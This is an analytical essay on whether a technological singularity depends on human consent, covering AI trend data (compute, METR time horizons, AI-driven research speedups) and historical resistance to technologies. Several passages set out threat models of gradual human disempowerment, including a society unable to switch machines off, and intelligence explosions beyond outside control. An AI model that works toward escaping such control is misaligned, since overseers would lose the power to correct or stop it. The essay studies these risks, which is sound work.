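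Cooperating with a superintelligence is also different from consenting to a singularity. A superintelligence that needs a factory has to find someone willing to build it, and that person agrees only to a contract. If one supplier refuses, another may accept. The need for cooperation slows the machine down, but it gives people a veto only if they act together or one of them controls something the machine cannot get elsewhere.

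The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound, but they reject visions of the future that treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Their main opponents are people who expect superintelligence soon. *AI 2027*, for example, describes a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years.

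In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. Developers create a capability, developers turn it into a product, users learn to work with the product, and organizations and laws change to accommodate it. Each stage has its own speed limit. For nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone used them. That changed when the company made ChatGPT switch to them automatically. Institutions can be slower still. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the problems this causes.

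Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and harms come from its deployment, which gives individuals, companies and governments many chances to shape them. In September 2025 they thought developers were nowhere near building machines that could improve themselves without help, but they did not rest their case on this. Even a machine that could redesign itself would run into outside limits, such as laws and its users' habits, that better technical design does not remove. They write that many of the limits on AI's power are external "and should be". They openly call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and the prediction fails if people stop maintaining the limits.

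*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It also argues that because AI is not normal, the United States must keep control of its direction, which repeats the argument from competition. Unlike electricity, which spread slowly, a sufficiently capable AI might itself shorten each of the four stages by helping to write the new regulations, retrain the staff and redesign the product. How much it could shorten them depends on how far people let it take part.

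*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) makes a similar complaint about writers who treat AGI as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. The complaint is fair when applied to anyone who treats a better model as if it had already transformed the economy. It is a weaker objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, which could happen while hospitals and courts were still using older software. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect a delay between invention and social change, but less reason to think that anyone outside the laboratory could prevent the invention.

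### Human agency and the prospect of war

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, objects on political grounds to treating the singularity as inevitable. Around the time of his book *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he argued that technology does not create itself. He thinks people should believe in human agency partly because the belief supports an economy in which they can earn their own way and invent their own lives. He thinks a society that plays down agency in effect denies people influence and dignity. He recommended thinking of AI as a tool, and as a kind of collaboration among the people whose work went into it, in his 2023 *New Yorker* essay "There Is No A.I."

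Lanier gives people a reason to want control, but no evidence that they have enough of it. An intelligence explosion would start from the kind of tools he describes, but his description of technology would then stop being true.

His suspicion of inevitability has surprising support from Vinge. When Yudkowsky argued in the 1998 discussion that a singularity was both good and practically unavoidable, Vinge admitted that he wanted to agree, but noted that the same pair of claims had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not they were true. He added that sometimes both claims are correct. Anyone who believes both has no reason to resist, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

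Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains, expected people to resist violently. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects. The Cosmists would consider building them humanity's destiny, while the Terrans would consider the risk of extinction unacceptable. The Terrans would have to attack before the machines existed, because afterward it would be too late, and the Cosmists would know this and prepare. De Garis forecast a war late in this century that would kill billions of people.

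His forecast is speculative and extreme, but it shows that humanity may neither consent nor refuse as a whole. If one group is determined to build the machines and another is determined to stop it, the outcome depends on which group has more power. De Garis also assumes that the decision will be visible, since Terrans can fight a war over artilects only if they can tell that someone is about to build one.

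### Handing over power by degrees

People who think consent is necessary often add that humanity would never be foolish enough to hand power to machines. In his 2000 essay proposing relinquishment, Joy quotes a well-known answer to this. He found the passage in a book by Kurzweil and learned only after reading it that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the passage.

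Kaczynski suggested that people would lose power to machines without deliberately giving it up or having it seized. They would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions brought better results. In time, the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for people to make intelligently. People could no longer switch the machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily that doing so would amount to suicide.

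This could happen without anyone noticing a decisive moment. Suppose that each year an organization hands machines 5 per cent of the decisions its people still make. After 14 years people make about half of the original decisions, and after 45 years about a tenth. The first step is the largest, at one decision in twenty, and each later step is smaller, so anyone who objects in the thirtieth year is objecting to a smaller change than those everybody has already accepted.

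*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops the idea most fully. According to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), they expect people to lose influence in several parts of society at once. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then takes over decisions. In culture, AI-made material crowds out human work and may exploit people's weaknesses. In politics, a state run largely by AI becomes effective but no longer gives citizens a way to take part. This loss of influence would be practically irreversible, even though nobody chose it.

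Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If machines produce the wealth and do the fighting, the government loses that reason to keep them content. Workers can no longer strike effectively once nobody needs their labor. So each time people hand over work to machines, they become a little less able to refuse the next time.

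This is a serious objection to the comforting version of the consent claim, in which humanity faces a decision and says no. It does not refute the claim that the outcome depends on choices people could make differently, because drift consists entirely of such choices, and any of the early ones could go the other way. But each person consents only to a small convenience, and nobody asks them about the total. A firm that refuses to delegate may also lose business to firms that do.

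Gradual disempowerment could also happen without a singularity. The machines Kaczynski describes could run society without being superintelligent, and change could remain slow. But a society that had already handed most decisions to machines would find it hard to stop an intelligence explosion if one began.

### Jedlička's social singularity

Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these accounts leave out conflict. He says they include plenty of feedback, but all of it makes the danger worse. For example, losing jobs weakens workers, which makes it easier to replace more of them. In his view, the accounts treat people as though they would watch this happen without forming an opinion. A related model, in which AI reaches a singularity by improving itself, explicitly assumes no outside disruption apart from limited resources. Jedlička considers that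 highly unlikely in any real society.

Jedlička describes several ways opposition could form. People respond to what they believe about a technology, even if they are wrong, so they can be just as angry at AI when the layoffs they blame on it were caused by bad management. Organizers can then turn that anger into a movement, and he notes that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier generations were. A machine that manages people's lives too closely may also provoke resistance because, according to reactance theory, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom they value become motivated to get it back.

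People who depend on AI could also become its defenders. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of employees, suppliers and investors whose income depends on AI, perhaps joined by people who have grown attached to AI companions. People who had lost work or independence would oppose them. He therefore expects conflict but does not assume that the opponents would win.

His main proposal is to separate the technological singularity from what he calls a social singularity, an upheaval caused by people expecting a technological singularity. The upheaval has to be powerful enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI, which rules out ordinary protest and regulatory delay. It can happen before any machine has crossed a technical threshold, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The depositors' false prediction comes true because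 they act on it, but a prediction of a singularity might instead frighten people into preventing one.

According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to hold off a revolution, though he complains that they treat the subject only in passing. Their point has some force. Timing would be decisive, because an uprising against a government that still needs human soldiers is very different from one against a government that does not. In terms of Benford's equation, backlash would have to grow faster than dependence, or be strong before dependence had gone far. Jedlička gives reasons to expect backlash but no way to compare the two rates.

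He admits that nobody can predict the timing or character of a social singularity, since revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them. Its outcome is also unknowable. It might prevent a technological singularity, or the singularity might follow anyway because people ignored the warnings. A failed revolt might strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades, or settle a society's path permanently. He also allows that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them.

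These admissions make his account difficult to test, because both quiet acceptance of AI today and widespread protest are compatible with it. Its main value is that forecasters who assume a passive public now have to defend that assumption. Jedlička also expects reactions to differ between countries, which weakens the case that an upheaval would prevent superintelligence. If an upheaval stopped AI in Europe but not in the United States and China, it would change who built superintelligence more than whether anyone built it.

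### Whose consent counts

The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, compares inventing a technology to opening a door. People choose whether to open it, and then whether to walk through. Different people usually make these two choices. A software explosion might need consent from only one company and its government, while transforming the economy would need it from millions of people.

Suppose ten laboratories could each start an intelligence explosion, and each is 90 per cent likely to hold back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 per cent, which leaves about a 65 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. Now suppose that transforming an economy requires ten groups to agree, including regulators, unions, insurers and power companies, and each is 90 per cent likely to do so. If they also decide independently, the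 chance that all ten agree is again about 35 per cent, so the transformation will probably fail even though each group is likely to agree.

So the same amount of reluctance can be useless against invention and very effective against adoption. Real cases are less extreme than the example. Laboratories do not decide independently, and one law can bind every laboratory in a country, which leaves one chance of failure instead of ten. Reluctance can also fail to stop adoption, because a veto works only when nobody can replace whoever holds it, and AI companies can sometimes choose another insurer or move to a state with looser rules.

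It is uncertain how small a group could carry out an intelligence explosion by itself. In the 1998 discussion, Anders Sandberg, who also wrote about the future of technology, asked how large a group would have to be to continue technological development indefinitely without outside help. He guessed somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy, because advanced projects need specialists in so many fields. If AI can do the specialists' work, a smaller group would be enough, and fewer people's refusal would matter.

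Laboratories do depend on a wider public before that point. They need chips, electricity and years of income, and customers, investors and local officials can withhold these. But a customer who pays for help with a spreadsheet is deciding whether to buy that help, and an official who approves a data center is deciding about land, water and jobs, so neither is deciding whether an intelligence explosion should happen. A legislature is better placed to decide that, but it can do so in time only if someone tells it what is happening inside the laboratories.

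## What the hardware and software trends show

The inevitability claim relies heavily on measured trends, and Moore's law is the oldest of them. In 1965 the chip engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. The later forecast held up well. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) puts the best circuits at 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. That is a roughly 33-million-fold increase, or 25 doublings in 50 years.

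People also use the name "Moore's law" loosely for a doubling of computers' speed and capacity every 18 months, as the computer scientist Ed Felten does in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. At that rate, speed and capacity would double 33 times in 50 years, a gain of roughly ten billion times. If doubling took two years instead, the gain would be about 300 times smaller, so a long forecast depends heavily on which trend the forecaster extends. Felten adds that exponential growth is not special in itself, and that computing stood out because it grew so fast. A bank account that pays 1 per cent interest also grows exponentially, but it takes 70 years to double.

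Kurzweil regards Moore's law as the latest part of a longer curve. His graph of how much computing a fixed sum buys starts with mechanical calculators and continues through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. He generalizes this pattern into a law of accelerating returns, under which people invent a new technology when an existing one nears a barrier, and the rate of growth itself rises. In a 2001 essay he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

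The essay includes a small model. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *V* the computing power that a given sum buys. Better knowledge makes better computers, so *V* = *aW*. Computers also help people gain knowledge, and they help more when people buy more of them, so *W* grows at the rate *bNV*, where *N* is spending on computing. Together these give

d*W*/d*t* = *abNW*.

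Under Kurzweil's law, knowledge grows exponentially if spending is constant. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising, which gives Kurzweil his "double exponential". So even his law depends partly on what people decide to buy. Constant spending would slow the curve, but growth would stop only if spending ended.

Kurzweil often remarks that wars and depressions left the curve of computing per dollar smooth. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the trend doesn't depend on people's choices, because none of those events was an attempt to stop computing. The Second World War even advanced it, since the American army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. His graph also has a logarithmic scale, which makes delays hard to see. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, a complete five-year halt would leave it at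 about a sixth of what it would otherwise have been, a gap few readers would notice on an axis that covers more than ten powers of ten.

### From transistors to training compute

Moore's law in its original sense is running out. According to Thorstad, many forecasters expect it to end this decade, and most of the others think it already has. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits are harder to keep cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Designers have kept transistor counts rising partly by joining chips. The 2022 figure of 114 billion matches the transistor count of Apple's M1 Ultra, which is two chips in one package.

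The chips that matter for AI have nevertheless kept improving. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the performance of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI training, grows by a factor of 1.38 a year (90 per cent interval 1.28–1.48), so it doubles in just over two years, close to the old pace. Performance in more precise 32-bit arithmetic grows by a factor of 1.28 a year and doubles in nearly three years. Gains in energy efficiency have slowed more clearly. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) cites Koomey's law, under which the computing done per unit of energy had doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. In the leading AI clusters that Pilz and colleagues studied, it doubled about every 28 months.

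Forecasters now pay more attention to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. It can grow much faster than chips improve, because developers can also buy more chips. Pilz and colleagues assembled data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The table gives the growth rates the researchers found, with 90 per cent intervals where they reported them, and the doubling times calculated from those rates.

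| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of leading clusters | 2.5× (2.4–2.7) | 9 months |
| Number of chips in them | 1.6× (1.5–1.8) | 18 months |
| Performance per chip in them | 1.6× (1.5–1.7) | 18 months |
| Cost of their hardware | 1.9× | about a year |
| Power they need | 2.0× | about a year |
| Training compute of notable models, since 2010 | 4.1× | 6 months |

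The data cover only an estimated 10–20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and the result depends somewhat on how the trend line is fitted. Summit, the fastest system of 2019, was well above the trend, so growth measured from it looks slower. Colossus, the fastest in March 2025, had just over 50 times Summit's performance, an increase of only about 1.9 times a year. But growth has not slowed since the paper appeared. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts. If power had doubled every year, the largest site would have needed about 850 megawatts by September 2026, when the research institute Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946.

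Better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The interval is wide because it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from better methods and how much from bigger models.

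### Measuring what the systems can do

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is meant to measure how capable a system is, which none of these figures shows directly. It combines results from many tests into one score. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (OpenAI's GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and estimates that it has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024.

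METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and found the length at which the curve crossed 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon may take only minutes on a task that takes a skilled person an hour, but it fails half the time at tasks of that length.

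In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a revised set of tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes. Horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole record since 2019. Other estimates of the recent trend are slightly slower. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on these results, estimates about tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 110 days, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

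The best models soon approached the limit of what the test could measure, since most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In March, METR (2026) warned that results were becoming more sensitive to analysts' choices, and reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. In May, it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's existing tasks.

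Errors like these have a fairly small effect on a forecast. If horizons double every four months, cutting them by 20 per cent delays the trend by less than six weeks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. Whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks remains untested. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

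Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was in the easier range. If horizons have kept growing at a steady rate since leaving that range, the underlying progress must have sped up.

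*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. For example, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, Epoch's index rose by 19 per cent, while METR's horizon rose about 61-fold. The best models have improved roughly linearly on Epoch's index since 2024, but exponentially on METR's scale. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. The curves are good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but their shape is little help in judging whether an explosion has begun.

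### Where the measured gains come from

Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models on such problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm. *METR Time Horizons* attributed the fast recent growth partly to this kind of training and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers could quickly increase reinforcement learning's share of their computing budget while that share was small, but not once it was large.

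METR's latest tests show uneven gains. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the researchers added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Growth on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential. But when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

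Results from everyday work are also less impressive than benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish real research tasks unaided. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. By October they did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. But they still failed more than half of the shorter tasks, so their 50 per cent horizon on this work was at most about three hours.

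In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that popular forecasts greatly overstate the length of task AI can handle in practice. He finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would predict. This is a strong objection to reading METR's horizons as a measure of ordinary work, but a weaker one to the direction of the trend, since success rates on OpenAI's real tasks roughly doubled in seven months.

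Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own capability index, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speedup to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

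METR warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos. Only the unreleased models rule that out. A public trend line therefore depends partly on what companies choose to release.

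### What a smooth curve proves

A technical trend can be smooth because people keep making the decisions that sustain it, and this is at least partly true of Moore's law. Nordmann (2008) argues in *Singular Simplicity* that the law predicted the development of chips so well partly because it shaped that development. The chip industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums on research to meet it.

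The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes such trends as self-fulfilling prophecies in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Engineers and investors expect a certain rate of improvement, so they assume that their rivals will achieve it. Each company then aims for roughly that rate, because it expects to lose its customers if it aims lower and risks failing if it aims much higher, and their combined efforts make the prediction come true.

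Moore's law became steadily more expensive to maintain, and companies kept it going by putting far more people and money into research. Thorstad cites an economic review which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. At 2014 productivity, a research effort the size of 1971's would have needed 36 years to achieve a doubling instead of two.

AI compute follows spending even more closely. According to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to make about $725 billion in capital investments that year, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. These figures cover more than AI, but they grew at nearly the same rate as the cost of the leading clusters. Those clusters grow largely because a few companies' boards approve larger budgets every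 year.

The trend can last only if boards keep approving much larger spending. Colossus cost about $7 billion. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if costs keep growing 1.9 times a year, the leading cluster of June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They think companies could find the money and the chips but might struggle to find that much power in one place. After another five years at the same rate, a single cluster would cost more than $4 trillion. Long before then, the builders would need funding from governments or a large part of the economy.

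Defenders of the inevitability claim can accept that these decisions are human and still argue that so many separate people have made the same ones for so long that no single refusal matters. The recent history of AI clusters supports them. In 2019 companies owned 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. Public systems then grew 1.9 times a year, compared with 2.7 times for companies. By 2025 companies owned 80 per cent, and overall growth had not slowed because they had made up for the slower public growth.

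But these decision-makers are less independent than their number suggests. About three quarters of the computing power that Pilz and colleagues recorded is in the United States, and Nvidia made most of the leading chips. Companies also raise money from investors who share the belief that larger models will pay off. One American law, a blockade of a few suppliers or a sudden loss of investors' confidence could affect nearly every builder at once.

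Many people acting independently can also change a trend without planning to. A well-known 1960 model of population growth, which Thorstad uses as a warning, fit the past data and implied that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, mostly because hundreds of millions of families chose to have fewer children, and the population in 2026 was a little over eight billion. This change needed no treaty, so the absence of a treaty on AI does not guarantee that the AI trends will continue. But families gained no advantage over their neighbors by having more children when the neighbors had fewer, whereas a company that keeps buying chips may gain a great deal when a rival stops.

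### If the number of chips stopped growing

If governments refused to let the largest AI clusters add chips, a hundredfold gain in performance would take about twice as long, assuming the chips kept improving at the same rate. Cluster performance grows by a factor of 2.5 a year because the number of chips and the performance per chip each grow by a factor of about 1.6 (1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56). At that rate, a hundredfold gain takes ln 100 / ln 2.5, or about 5.0 years. With the number of chips frozen, it would take ln 100 / ln 1.6, or about 9.8 years. The interval for growth in chip performance, a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year, gives a range of roughly 9 to 11 years.

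The freeze would delay the hundredfold gain by about five years. The delay could be longer, because the leading clusters have benefited from adopting the newest chips first. If their chips improved only at the average rate for AI chips, a factor of 1.38 a year, the gain would take about 14 years. Chipmakers with fewer sales would probably also spend less on research.

Better algorithms would partly offset the freeze. If the estimate by Ho and colleagues still holds, algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.8 times a year. Multiplying this by the growth in hardware gives what forecasters call effective compute, which would grow about 7 times a year without the freeze and 4.5 times with it. A hundredfold gain would take 2.4 years without the freeze and 3.1 with it, a delay of only eight months. Even if governments stopped all growth in hardware, efficiency alone would produce the same gain in about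 four and a half years, or between three and eight given the uncertainty in the estimate.

This probably understates what a freeze would do. Researchers need chips to test new methods, and some methods may help only at a larger scale, so progress in algorithms would probably slow as well. But a limit on each cluster would be easy to get around. Pilz and colleagues expect companies short of electricity to spread a training run across several sites, and companies could do the same to avoid a limit on chips. A lasting limit would have to cover a developer's total computing power, and to prevent further progress altogether it would also have to stop people from inventing better algorithms.

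### Objections to extending the curves

In 2010, Chalmers thought that software was the biggest bottleneck to a singularity because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends could not predict its date. This objection is weaker now, because developers have made much of the progress since then by training larger networks on more data, and they have also improved their methods quickly. The remaining objection is that nobody has yet found a way to train good judgment as reliably as programming.

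Walsh noted in 2016 that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, had become much better at recognizing speech and images but had not improved itself. People had worked hard for every improvement to the algorithms. He warned against confusing skill at a task with the ability to become more skilled. METR's findings at Anthropic count against his argument, since AI now seems to speed up the work of improving AI. But people still direct most of that work, so Walsh could reply that the systems are still not improving themselves.

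One contributor to the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea thought that people always watch whichever quantity is about to peak. They had plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. He wrote that extending a trend without analyzing its causes was just a mental exercise, and recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Computing power has grown for almost three more decades, so it was not about to peak in 1998. He was right that people would change what they watched, and forecasters have moved from transistor counts to training compute to time horizons. But METR's older tasks stopped being useful because the models kept improving and outgrew them.

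Diminishing returns are the most serious of these objections. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Machines doing AI research would face the same problem, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them. Bottlenecks would slow progress further. If programmers speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

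Thorstad uses a formula from Bostrom in which the rate at which machine intelligence grows equals the design effort that goes into it divided by the difficulty of the next improvement. Growth can stay steady while difficulty increases rapidly if effort increases as fast, as it did for Moore's law. Hanson observed in 1998 that computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' tasks had become harder. If METR is right about Anthropic, effort has recently grown faster than difficulty at one leading company, largely because AI now supplies some of the effort. METR also saw no evidence that anything would greatly slow progress over the next 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR had changed its mind several times about what might slow it and was not confident.

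So the claim that diminishing returns are already slowing AI looks weaker than it did in 2024. But Thorstad's main argument is about whether fast growth can last until machines are many times more intelligent than people, as an intelligence explosion requires, and one good year cannot show that it will. If progress gets harder as he expects, keeping up the pace will take ever more effort. As long as most of that effort comes from paid human researchers, investors and governments can slow progress by declining to increase funding. They lose much of that influence if AI systems can supply the extra effort, although the systems would still need chips and electricity.

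## What past attempts to stop a technology show

Governments and investors have refused to fund promising technologies, and scientists, voters and rioters have tried to stop others. Since 2022 several researchers have collected such cases to judge whether people could hold back AI. They disagree about what counts as a case, and their conclusions depend heavily on the definition they use.

### How researchers chose their cases

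Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) challenges the idea that technology follows a fixed path. By slowing a technology, she means reducing the general pace of progress, moving effort to less risky work, or halting some kinds of work until people are confident they are safe. She lists valuable technologies that she guesses are far behind where they could be because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere). Another is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

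Grace also thinks that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold affected bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody was resisting penicillin, so the delay is not an example of refusal, but it is evidence against the idea that valuable inventions arrive as soon as they are possible.

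*Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by Grace's colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, applies a stricter test. It counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes projects that people dropped because they would be unprofitable. Jeffrey Heninger has studied three cases in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and nuclear power at $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

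Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from the three cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* He thinks the best reason to doubt them is that it is unclear who could have collected this money. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, is better public health, which a power company cannot sell.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has made the broadest survey. He reports that his working list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more research. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples with very different causes. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, apparently because nobody thought of it until 1733. English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Governments abandoned radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered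 aircraft and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb. Maas finds that genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure explains only a few cases. Those few bear most directly on the consent claim.

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) instead picked cases because they resembled AI. He asked who was developing each technology, how much commercial and strategic value it had, and whether people feared a catastrophe. He included only cases with a protest movement and estimated how much more likely the protests had made the result. He spent only a few hours on each case, so his percentages are informed guesses.

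Writers on AI compare it most often with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from this comparison. Critics object that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful where the two differ, because it can help identify nuclear policies that would fail for AI.

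### Machines, airliners and reactors

The best-known resistance to technology came from people with little power to enforce it. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Parliament made breaking textile machines a capital crime in 1812 and sent troops to protect the mills. Jedlička, who cites both revolts as precedents for resistance to AI, accepts that their direct effect was often short-lived.

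The farm laborers did somewhat better. Threshing machines were slow to return to some of the counties where the riots had been worst, partly because labor there was so cheap that many farmers gained little from using them. Mill owners had much more to gain from machines, and the government was willing to defend them, so mechanization continued whether or not the workers consented.

Opponents of the American supersonic airliner stopped it by persuading Congress to end its funding. The government had backed the project since 1963, and Boeing had won the contract to build it. Critics attacked its cost, its noise and its possible effects on the upper atmosphere. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop the funding, and the project ended.

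Rivals went ahead, as the argument from competition predicts. The Soviet Union carried passengers on a supersonic airliner for less than a year, and Britain and France flew Concorde commercially from 1976 to 2003. But only 14 Concordes flew for airlines, and no successor has carried passengers. The Senate gave up very little by refusing, so its vote is weak evidence that a country would give up something its rivals were profiting from.

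Nuclear power was more valuable. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected it to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied only about 20 per cent since the late 1980s, according to Heninger's AI Impacts essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. No reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023, although builders finished several started earlier, including one in Tennessee that took from 1973 to 2016.

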